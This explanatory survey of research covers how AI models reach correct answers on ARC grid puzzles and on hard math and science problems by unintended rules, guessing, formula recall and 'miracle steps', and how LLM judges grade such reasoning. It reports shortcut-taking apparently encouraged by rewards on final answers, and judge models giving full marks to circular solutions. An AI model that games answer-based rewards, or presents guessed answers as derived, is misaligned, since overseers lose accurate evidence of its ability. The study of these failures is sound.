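### The rules behind correct grids

In a study first posted in October 2025 and since revised, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a rule and a grid for each of the 480 test inputs. They compared the models' rules with unpublished rules from the participants in Moskvichev and colleagues' experiment. Those participants saw the puzzles as pictures and described their solution only after getting it right.

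One researcher classified each rule by hand, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreement. As a check, four team members independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of raters agreed 84.8% of the time on average, and their mean Cohen's κ was 0.70. Cohen's κ adjusts for chance agreement (here about 49%) in the same way as the correction for guessing. The categories are reasonably reliable, though pairs of raters still disagreed on about one rule in seven.

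The table shows the results when models received the grids as digits and could run Python code. The last four columns divide up the correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
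| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

In the same data, o3's grid was right in about 264 of 275 cases (96%) when it stated the intended rule, and in about 76 of 137 cases (55%) when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 54%. So an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration often failed on the next grid. Some of this difference may arise because models use unintended rules more often on harder tasks, where they would make more mistakes anyway.

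Many of the unintended rules used the order of the colour codes, as Gemini's did. Others were so narrow that they described each demonstration separately. In one task about horizontal and vertical lines, the only plausible answers were a line at the top and a line on the right, so o3 could be right about half the time without knowing what determined the correct one. Unintended rules were most common in tasks about one shape lying on top of another, where they made up 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations.

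A model's rule for a task also varied between attempts. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the test inputs three times, and only about 55% of the rules fell into the same category every time. The overall rates were stable, but a single answer is weak evidence of how a model will approach the same puzzle again.

### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

Inferring a rule from examples is induction, and a handful of examples will always fit many rules, so a rule that fits every demonstration is not invalid. Beger and colleagues say they don't regard unintended rules as incorrect. Chollet's puzzles rely on a further assumption, that a simple combination of ideas about objects, numbers and geometry describes a puzzle better than a complicated one. By that standard, removing the top and bottom shapes is a better rule than sorting by size and colour code. But simplicity depends on how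 the solver receives the puzzle, and comparing two digits is simple for a system that receives the grid as digits.

Some unintended rules are also close to the intended concept. In a task about containment, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched black cells connected to the edge of the grid, which is nearly a definition of being outside. The rule would fail on a thick magenta object, whose inner cells touch no black ones, but it is much closer to the concept than a rule about colour codes. The 27% therefore includes rules of very different quality.

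The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding these raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, since vague descriptions are often just careless, but the gap between people and the models could still be much smaller than reported.

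Nobody recorded the rules behind people's wrong grids, but other studies suggest that many of those rules differed from the intended ones. According to *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), people solving ARC puzzles often infer a rule simpler than the correct one, such as always applying the same rotation when the puzzle requires finding which rotation fits. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports that different people often made the same mistakes, sometimes following assumptions that the examples contradicted.

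People also saw the grids as pictures, in which no colour is greater than another. They might have used the numeric colour codes too if they had received rows of digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that high scores on these digit grids show humanlike abstraction, and the objection doesn't affect that argument.

They also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", which leaves the puzzle unchanged. Over two runs, accuracy on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The model evidently relied on the usual format. It may have used the order of the digits, or it may have had more practice reading grids written with digits.

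The stated rules are self-reports and, like other written reasoning, may not reflect what produced the answer. But in the experiment with digits, the grid followed the stated rule in 98% of the cases that the researchers could assess for o3, 94% for Gemini and 92% for Claude.

All three models are now old. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that by November 2026, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had each scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 93.8% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Those scores count correct grids, and Beger and colleagues did not classify the rules of any model this recent.

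### Models that knew the rule but drew the wrong grid

When the models received pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The table compares the two rates across all 480 test inputs. The intended-rule figures for digits are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 60.4% | 46.0% |
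| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the tasks are given as pictures, accuracy understates how often the models found the intended rule. o3's grid was wrong in about half of the cases where it stated the intended rule, compared with 4% when it received digits. Beger and colleagues traced many of the failures to perception. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours, and such errors appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python raised o3's accuracy on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grids.

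The rules were graded more leniently than the grids. A person judged whether each rule captured the right idea, while a grid had to match the correct answer in every cell. Any solver that makes small mistakes, human or machine, would therefore do better on the rules. Moskvichev and colleagues found that many human errors were near misses, such as copying an object to the right place but deleting the original.

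With grids given as digits, o3's accuracy was more than 20 points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Claude more often failed to apply the rule or to present the grid correctly. In a run without Python, Claude's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted grids with stray brackets, commas and other departures from the requested format.

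*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* also found correct answers that followed flawed reasoning and wrong answers that followed sound reasoning. Together, these made up 38% of 480 attempts at ConceptARC tasks. A second model judged the reasoning without considering whether the answer was right.

### Ten test inputs per task

Giving a solver more test inputs for the same demonstrations can expose unintended rules, even if no one reads the rules. If a rule produces the right grid for half of all inputs, it will pass three independent inputs one time in eight, but ten only one time in 1,024.

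This works only if the unintended rule gives a wrong answer on at least one of the inputs. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That share doesn't determine which shape is underneath, but according to Beger and colleagues the rule would have worked on all three of the task's test inputs. Adding more inputs in which the bottom shape also filled the smallest share would not have exposed the error.

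In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates tasks from three parts: a layout, a condition that selects some of the objects, and an action to perform on them. In one task, the layout might be a box surrounded by markers, the condition "inside the box" and the action "turn green". Changing the condition to "above the line" gives a task about a different concept. They used the program to build ConceptARC-100, which has 100 tasks for each of the original 16 concepts, with three demonstrations and ten test inputs per task. Reviewers found faults in 6.2% of the tasks, and the researchers corrected them.

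Of the eight open-weight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5% of the test inputs right. It solved all ten inputs in 23.2% of the tasks and at least one in 93.2%. The table compares these figures with two extreme possibilities.

| | Observed | Every input an independent 63.5% chance | Each task solved completely or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 23.2% | 1.1% | 63.5% |
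| At least one right | 93.2% | over 99.9% | 63.5% |

The 1.1% is 0.635¹⁰. The observed figure can be much higher because some tasks are easier for the model than others. If pₜ is the model's chance of success on each input of task t, the expected share of fully solved tasks is the average of pₜ¹⁰, which is always at least as large as the tenth power of the average pₜ. For example, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half will fully solve 50% of them, although raising its overall accuracy of 50% to the tenth power gives only 0.1%.

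The model's successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. This could have happened because the model found a rule that worked only for some tasks, or because some tasks had smaller grids that were easier to write out. Beating 1.1% is therefore not evidence that the model used the intended concepts.

In the remaining 70% of tasks, it solved between one and nine inputs. An unintended rule that works only sometimes would produce this result, but so would mistakes in applying the intended rule. A solver that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting ten answers in a row correct. The model also answered each input in a separate response, so it had to infer the rule again each time and may have inferred different ones. Mondorf and colleagues asked only for grids, so we can't tell from their scores which of these explanations applies.

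They also reported no human accuracy, so it is unclear how many tasks a person would fully solve. The tasks do seem solvable, based on the manual review and on the 68.9% of tasks in which at least one model solved every test input.

Qwen3.5-27B scored much higher on the original ConceptARC, at 86.7%. The model may have trained on those tasks, which have been public since 2023, and Mondorf and colleagues judged the new tasks to be no harder. But the format also changed, which may explain why the model's accuracy on counting tasks fell from 91% to 33%. The new tasks show the count as stripes drawn over the input grid instead of as a separate bar.

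Another experiment suggests that too few demonstrations are part of the problem. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small vision model, VARC, on the demonstrations alone. With three demonstrations per task, it got 17.6% of the test inputs right and fully solved 2% of the tasks, compared with 77.4% and 58.3% when it had 24. Extra demonstrations can eliminate unintended rules that fit the first three, but they also give a small network more data to learn from.

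### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in a grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five models to use the rule of each ARC puzzle in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair that does, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On 400 public ARC puzzles, the models correctly produced 63% to 89% of the ordinary test grids but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

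Part of that drop is expected, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. The models' rate of passing all five was 7 to 18 points higher than it would have been if the results had been independent, so success was again concentrated in certain puzzles. The tests still provided information that ordinary accuracy didn't, since Claude Opus 4.6 beat Kimi K2.5 by 24 points on ordinary grids, but the two passed all five tests about equally often.

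Even passing all five tests once was weak evidence of a reliable skill. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had done this, ten more times each, with new examples where possible. It failed at least once on 15. The models mostly ran with low reasoning effort and might have done better with more.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell also found that models contradicted rules they had written correctly, giving wrong answers on puzzles for which they had written a working program. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the program agreed with the answer only 21% of the time. The mistakes themselves matter more than this low figure, which is nearly inevitable because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer.

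The models were worst at rejecting wrong grids that people had made. On 50 new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of these grids. Such grids often come from a related but mistaken reading of the puzzle. A few may follow another rule that fits the demonstrations, and accepting those would be reasonable.

### What the models group together

Mondorf and colleagues also examined whether models represent the concepts internally. They recorded each model's activity just after it read a task's third demonstration, averaged it over eight sets of demonstrations, and measured how close the averages for different tasks were. If a model represents a property clearly, the averages for two tasks that share it should be closer than those for two tasks that don't. By chance, this would be true of half the comparisons.

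In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks with similar layouts were closest. In later layers, the action mattered most. For example, tasks that involve recolouring objects were close together whether the objects were inside a box or above a line. At the peak, tasks with the same action were closer in 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 64.5% for tasks with the same concept and 57.7% for tasks with the same selecting condition. The figure for action fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared tasks whose grids looked alike, so the grouping doesn't just reflect similar colours and sizes.

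The model had therefore formed some abstractions that apply across different rules, but they matched what the solver must do more closely than the concepts that define the benchmark. Half of the 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", lie mainly in the selecting condition, which had the weakest effect on the grouping. The model may still have had those concepts, because a measure of overall distance can miss a property that affects only a small part of the activity. In VARC, tasks that enlarged objects inside a region did form a separate subgroup from tasks that enlarged objects outside one.

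The evidence is also only correlational. Unlike Bertolazzi and colleagues in their work on validity and plausibility, Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the model's activity to see whether its answers changed, so the model might not use these groupings when it solves a puzzle.

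## Science problems solved by search and guessing

As with the ConceptARC grids, a model may answer a mathematics or science problem correctly without using the idea the problem was written to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in models' solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a correct answer that depends on such a shortcut a solution hack.

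### What counts as a solution hack

A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but it replaces an essential step of the reasoning the problem is meant to test with a method experts would not accept for that problem. Experts may accept several methods, so a solution isn't a hack just because it differs from the reference solution.

Ren and colleagues apply three criteria:

- The shortcut replaces a step that the item is meant to test, and not just an incidental calculation.
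- It bypasses the targeted ability instead of exercising it in another way.
- The reasoning doesn't establish the answer independently. It may show only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

They sorted the shortcuts into five types and a remainder. The table gives each type's share of the hacks in each subject.

| Type | What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
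| Numerical search | Closes in on the answer by repeated calculation | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Formula guessing | Recalls or guesses a formula instead of deriving it | 44% | 66% | 19% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks that it fits | 25% | 12% | 60% |
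| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 7% | 19% | 15% |

These shares are rough. When an early version of the automatic check and a human expert both labeled a solution a hack, they assigned it the same type only 48% of the time.

In a physics problem, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the forces, recalled that the answer was a parabola and added a two-line justification. In a chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the figure matched and stopped without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

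Testing compounds can also be legitimate. In a similar problem, a model first derived an equation that any answer had to satisfy. It then tried iron, checked all the conditions and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count this solution as clean. They also advise against using their audit on tests of factual knowledge, where recalling the answer is the intended method. An early version flagged 75.5% of solutions to such questions.

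### Six consecutive primes

In one mathematics problem, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model reasoned that the primes must be close to the number's sixth root, about 200,162. It tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied sets of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model replaced the intended number-theoretic derivation with a numerical search and verified only that its candidate matched the product.

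In this problem, however, a match is conclusive, because no two sets of six consecutive primes have the same product. There are also few sets to test. In a smaller version of the problem, two consecutive primes have a product of 323. The square root of 323 is just under 18, so one prime must be below 18 and the other above it. The nearest primes are 17 and 19, and 17 × 19 = 323. With six primes, at least one must be below the sixth root of the product and at least one above it, which leaves only five possible sets. If the model tested the primes correctly, its search established the answer, and the solution doesn't meet the third criterion for a hack.

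Whether the search was a cheat depends on what the item was meant to test. The search avoided the test if the item was meant to test a particular way of factoring large numbers. But if it was meant to test whether a solver could find the primes, estimating their size and searching nearby is a sound method, which a mathematician with a computer might well use. The search for countermodels in Rabern and colleagues' logic problems was likewise legitimate because the solver could prove that what it found was correct.

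The label "hack" therefore covers two different faults. The thallium solution didn't justify its answer. The prime solution did, but by a method the item's author may not have wanted. Both are poor evidence of the ability the item was meant to test, but only the thallium solution is also poor evidence of valid reasoning.

Some tests avoid this ambiguity because their designers know which step is decisive. *Not What You Meant* (2026) includes logic problems whose rules conflict, leaving no consistent set of conclusions (called a stable model). Under one standard reading, a statement follows if it is true in every stable model, so when there are none, every statement follows. A language model that overlooks the conflict can still get the right answer by applying the rules one after another. A correct answer counted as "earned" only if the language model stated in its trace that there was no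 stable model. Nearly all the leading models' correct answers were earned, compared with 1 of 23 for a Qwen model and none of 25 for Llama 3.

### Three hundred solutions and a panel of models

Science problems need expert judgement. Ren and colleagues collected 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 100 in each subject. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field labelled 35.2% of the solutions as hacks and the rest as clean. This isn't an estimate of how common hacks are, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an early automatic check had flagged.

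The same three models then served as a panel of judges. Each saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and the majority decided. No model voted on its own solutions, so for those the other two had to agree before the panel called a solution a hack. The published error rates cover 293 of the 300 solutions and give these counts:

| | Panel: hack | Panel: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: hack | 63 | 40 |
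| Experts: clean | 32 | 158 |

The panel agreed with the experts on 221 solutions, or 75%, and found 61% of the hacks the experts had identified. A judge that called everything clean would have agreed with the experts 65% of the time. Cohen's κ, which adjusts agreement for chance, is about 0.45. The experts considered a third of the solutions the panel flagged to be clean.

Some of the disagreement may come from the experts. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed. In other cases the automatic judge was plainly wrong. One model's solution included a claim to have verified exhaustively that a number was prime, and the early automatic check accepted it. The expert calculated that the number was 23² × 1,867.

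Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions. But that balance depends on how common hacks are. If only 10 of 100 solutions were hacks, the same error rates would produce about 4 misses and 15 false alarms. A correction for how they chose the sample is better evidence of undercounting. It raised the estimated hack rate in every subject for the three models whose solutions the experts labelled, for example from about 13% to 22% in physics. However, the correction used the early automatic check instead of the panel, and the experts labelled no solutions from the other eight models. Undercounting is therefore likely for the three models but uncertain for the rest.

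Checking for ordinary mistakes would not give the same results. A check for incorrect steps alone flagged 85% of correct but hacked solutions and 53% of correct, clean ones. Many hacks contain mistakes, but so do many honest solutions, and a numerical search can contain none.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Derivation-adjusted accuracy is the share of all items on which the final answer is correct and the panel finds no hack. It can be calculated as

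accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers flagged as hacks).

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the items correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those correct answers. Its adjusted accuracy is 0.481 × (1 − 0.210), or 38.0%.

Ren and colleagues applied the measure to 3,528 solutions by eleven models, some of which are shown here. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy |
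|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of a model's correct answers. The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini. Gemini's place is doubtful because it was on the panel. Only the other two judges assessed its solutions, and both had to agree to flag one, while any two of three judges could flag a solution by GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 wasn't on the panel, so its lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't have this problem.

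The figures also show that a correct answer can reveal little about the method behind it. The panel found shortcuts in 22.0% of all GPT-5.5's solutions, including those with wrong answers. About 46% of the solutions with shortcuts ended in the right answer, compared with 49% of those without, so by the law of likelihood a correct answer favours a clean solution over a shortcut by only 1.06 to 1. For GPT-4.1, solutions with shortcuts were right 7% of the time and the others 14%, so the ratio is about 1.9 to 1. A shortcut is harder to detect from the answer when the model is good at guessing. These ratios depend on the panel's judgements, and the models may have taken shortcuts mainly on problems that were harder for them.

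### Harder problems and newer models

Shortcuts were rare on easy problems. The panel found them in 2.2% of solutions to textbook questions, compared with 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists.

The rates for harder problems come from all eleven models, including weak ones such as GPT-4.1, while the rate for easy problems comes only from strong models. When Ren and colleagues used only the strongest version of each model, the rates still rose with difficulty, but less steeply (2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%). The rates also include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, although the definition of a solution hack requires a correct answer. Part of the increase may therefore occur just because models guess when they are stuck, which happens more often on hard problems.

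Difficulty alone doesn't explain hack rates. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest in the study but had a hack rate of only 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest the rate is lower because many PHYBench answers are formulas, which are harder to find by trial than a whole number or the name of a compound. They did not test this by changing the answer format of the same problems.

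Newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts. The table shows the share of solutions with shortcuts for three model families on the same problems, from the oldest version to the newest.

| Family | Versions | Solutions with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

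Claude Opus 4.8 reversed the trend, taking more shortcuts and answering less accurately than its predecessor. One judge from outside the model family assessed all its versions, so the rates are comparable within a row. They are not comparable between rows because judges differ in strictness. On the same sample of 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46% and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 26%.

Ren and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, because a reward for the final answer makes guessing better than giving up. They didn't train any models to test this, and newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts despite further training.

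### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If a model takes a shortcut on a problem it could have solved properly, forbidding the shortcut should lead to a proper solution. Ren and colleagues tested this with their panel of three models, which made 1,008 attempts at competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam under each of five prompts. The four anti-shortcut prompts also let a model abstain by writing that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

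| Prompt | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Lists forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Requires proof that no other answer is possible | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Explains the grading but allows complete searches | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Requires a method in advance and a label for each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

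With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points and adjusted accuracy by 3.4. The difference between the two measures is the share of attempts that were correct but hacked, which fell from 6.8% to 2.0%. Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive the hacked answers, adjusted accuracy would have risen when they could no longer use shortcuts. Because it fell, they conclude that much of the lost score never reflected real ability.

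Added caution explains the fall in adjusted accuracy better than missing ability does, because the panel had accepted the lost solutions as properly derived. The strictest prompt told models to abstain if any key step was a guess, and Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 23.5% of the problems. Almost all of the fall came from Claude, whose adjusted accuracy went from 41.2% with the standard prompt to 33.0% with the strictest one. Gemini's fell by only 0.6 points and GPT-5.2's by 1.1. Claude's adjusted accuracy was 44.3% with the list of forbidden shortcuts, so it could derive many answers that it didn't give under the strictest prompt.

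The list of forbidden shortcuts gives better evidence that the models lacked ability. It roughly halved the share of correct but hacked attempts, from 6.8% to 3.5%, while adjusted accuracy hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that the models couldn't derive most of the answers they had stopped reaching by shortcuts. But adjusted accuracy would also have stayed about the same if the models had replaced some shortcuts with derivations and abstained on about as many problems that they had previously solved by derivation. Comparing the same problems under both prompts would show how often each change happened.

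On easier problems, the models could sometimes reach the answer without the shortcut. When the prompt required a proof that no other answer was possible, adjusted accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. In competition chemistry, two of the prompts raised it from 52.4% to 64.3%, a difference of only five solutions out of 42. A shortcut in a solution therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't have derived the answer.

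The experiment also changed two things at once, because the standard prompt didn't offer the option to abstain. Adding that option to the standard prompt would show how much of the effect came from being allowed to abstain.

### Miracle steps

A shortcut in a mathematical solution can appear as a sudden jump to the correct answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "miracle step" in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* for a correct result that follows confused or invalid work without any derivation. In one of their examples, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827 and then states the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

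Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Four annotators then examined its solutions to competition problems and found six kinds of false positive: miracle steps, generalisations from a few cases, mistakes that didn't affect the answer, neglected conditions such as the need to avoid dividing by zero, unproved assumptions that happened to hold, and numerical coincidences.

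One coincidence occurred in a problem about a point on a grid. Each round reflects the point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Each round turns (x, y) into (−x, 2 − y), so two rounds bring the point back to where it was, and it must have started at (−7, −1). The model worked backwards but counted each of the three movements as a whole round, so it undid only two of the six rounds. It still got the right answer because undoing any even number of rounds gives the same point.

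To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other false positives. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised answers during its original training and could jump to one when its derivation failed.

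The evidence for memorisation is only suggestive. The annotators found only 21 miracle steps, so the difference between 83% and 63% could partly be due to chance. Having the right answer among 64 candidates is also weak evidence of recall. For a problem whose answer was 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimation than recall. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation and that good guesses may also contribute.

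They also tested four stronger models on 32 questions. People checked every solution with a correct final answer and counted those with unsound reasoning.

| Model | False positives among correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 (48%) |

These rates don't show how common false positives are in general, because the 32 questions tend to produce them. The researchers chose questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 on questions like these is wide, from about 5% to 31%. The high rate for o4-mini may partly reflect its very short solutions, which left out steps that the annotators needed to see.

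Stronger models could still produce false positives, but the faults varied in seriousness. On one question about pairs of positive numbers, Claude found the correct pair by trial and claimed without proof that it was the only one, omitting the main part of the argument. GPT-5 made a less serious mistake on the same question, missing the case of a zero denominator when it simplified the equation.

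Mang and colleagues then trained the small model with a reward for its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a second small model learned to score solutions by it. The number of miracle steps fell to 50, from 175 with training on final answers alone. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, with Gemini judging which solutions were sound.

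People's judgements of a smaller sample suggest a more modest improvement. The judges found false positives in about 38% of the correct-answer solutions from the model trained on final answers and 33% of those from the model trained with marking schemes, a difference that could be due to chance. The new reward seems to have changed the kinds of fault more than how often they occurred. Solutions became longer, and the number of mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. For example, the model trained with marking schemes solved the grid problem correctly but then made a mistake while checking its answer.

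### The most confident traces

A model may write a good solution on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, propose grading only the traces in which a model is most confident, since a system that generates several answers often picks one by confidence. Their method has three steps:

1. The model attempts each problem 16 times. Its confidence in a trace is the average probability it gave to the least likely 10% of the tokens it wrote.
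2. The researchers pool all the traces from a benchmark, keep the most confident 10% and draw a sample of 50.
3. GPT-4o-mini grades each sampled trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality.

Faithfulness here means that the text is consistent and has no unjustified leaps, not that it reflects what produced the answer. If the four grades are s₁ to s₄, the trace's score is

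¼ Σ (sᵢ − 1)/4,

which runs from 0 to 1. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average over the sampled traces, multiplied by 100.

Pathak and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On a set of MATH problems, a small version of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both scored 63.6% accuracy, but their filtered scores were 94.0 and 77.5. Across six benchmarks, the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked seventh by filtered score.

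A low score for a reasoning trace doesn't necessarily mean that the model reached its answer by a shortcut. One problem asks how many pages a day Frank reads if he finishes a 249-page book in three days. Phi-4-Reasoning divided 249 by 3 and got 83, then repeated sentences about producing its final answer for about 8,600 characters. GPT-4o-mini gave the trace 5 for factuality, 2 for faithfulness and 1 each for coherence and utility, an overall score of 31 out of 100, although the calculation was valid. The repetition also made the model look more confident, because repeated words are easy to predict, so filtering by confidence favoured such traces. Phi-4-Reasoning's average score was 81.5 for the most confident half of its traces but 69.7 for the most confident tenth.

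The grading can also penalise a model for correcting itself. An even smaller version of DeepSeek R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, was asked to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132. It first gave the greatest common factor as 4, then corrected this to 12 by factorising both numbers, confirmed it by another method and answered 23. The trace was untidy but contained a valid derivation, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 2 out of 5 on every measure.

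The grades are approximate. They were within one point of a human grader's grade 78% of the time, but two graders who chose numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence that GPT-4o-mini and people tend to grade the same traces higher.

The filter works best against lucky answers in traces where the model had low confidence in its steps. It does little to screen out memorised solutions, because a model can reproduce them with high confidence.

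## Models asked to grade correct answers with broken reasoning

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers usually ask a language model to check the reasoning when they have thousands of solutions, as Ren and colleagues did with their panel for science problems. A capable model can often solve the problem itself, which helps it catch wrong answers. But if it recognises the right answer at the end of a solution, it may approve the reasoning without checking it properly.

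In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to grade solutions with correct answers but broken reasoning. They first posted the study in June 2026 and have since added newer models.

### Four ways to break a solution

The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, a newer test of whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution. Sun and colleagues made 1,001 flawed solutions and checked them by hand. Each has one of four flaws:

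- **Missing premises (258 solutions).** The question lacks a fact that it needs, and the solution uses the fact anyway.
- **Shuffled reasoning (259).** The steps are in random order, so some rely on results that come later.
- **Missing reasoning (228).** The solution skips an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning (256).** The solution asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote these.

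One problem is to find how many trucks Jeff has if he has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution cites invented rules such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20". GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. It credited the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote, and dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary but harmless.

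The grade was too generous, but not absurd. The solution says that 20 is the number which, "when doubled to represent cars", completes the set of 60. That states the right condition in words, and only one number meets it, but the student never did the arithmetic.

Sun and colleagues also made two control sets of 861 solutions each. One contains sound reference solutions to the original problems, and the other contains flawed solutions with wrong answers. A judge that looked only at the answer would grade both sets correctly. It would wrongly accept the flawed solutions with right answers, just as someone who judged syllogisms by their conclusions would accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

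The judge models were given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and graded the solution from 0 to 3. The prompt included six graded examples and an instruction to grade strictly on the reasoning. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one.

| | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
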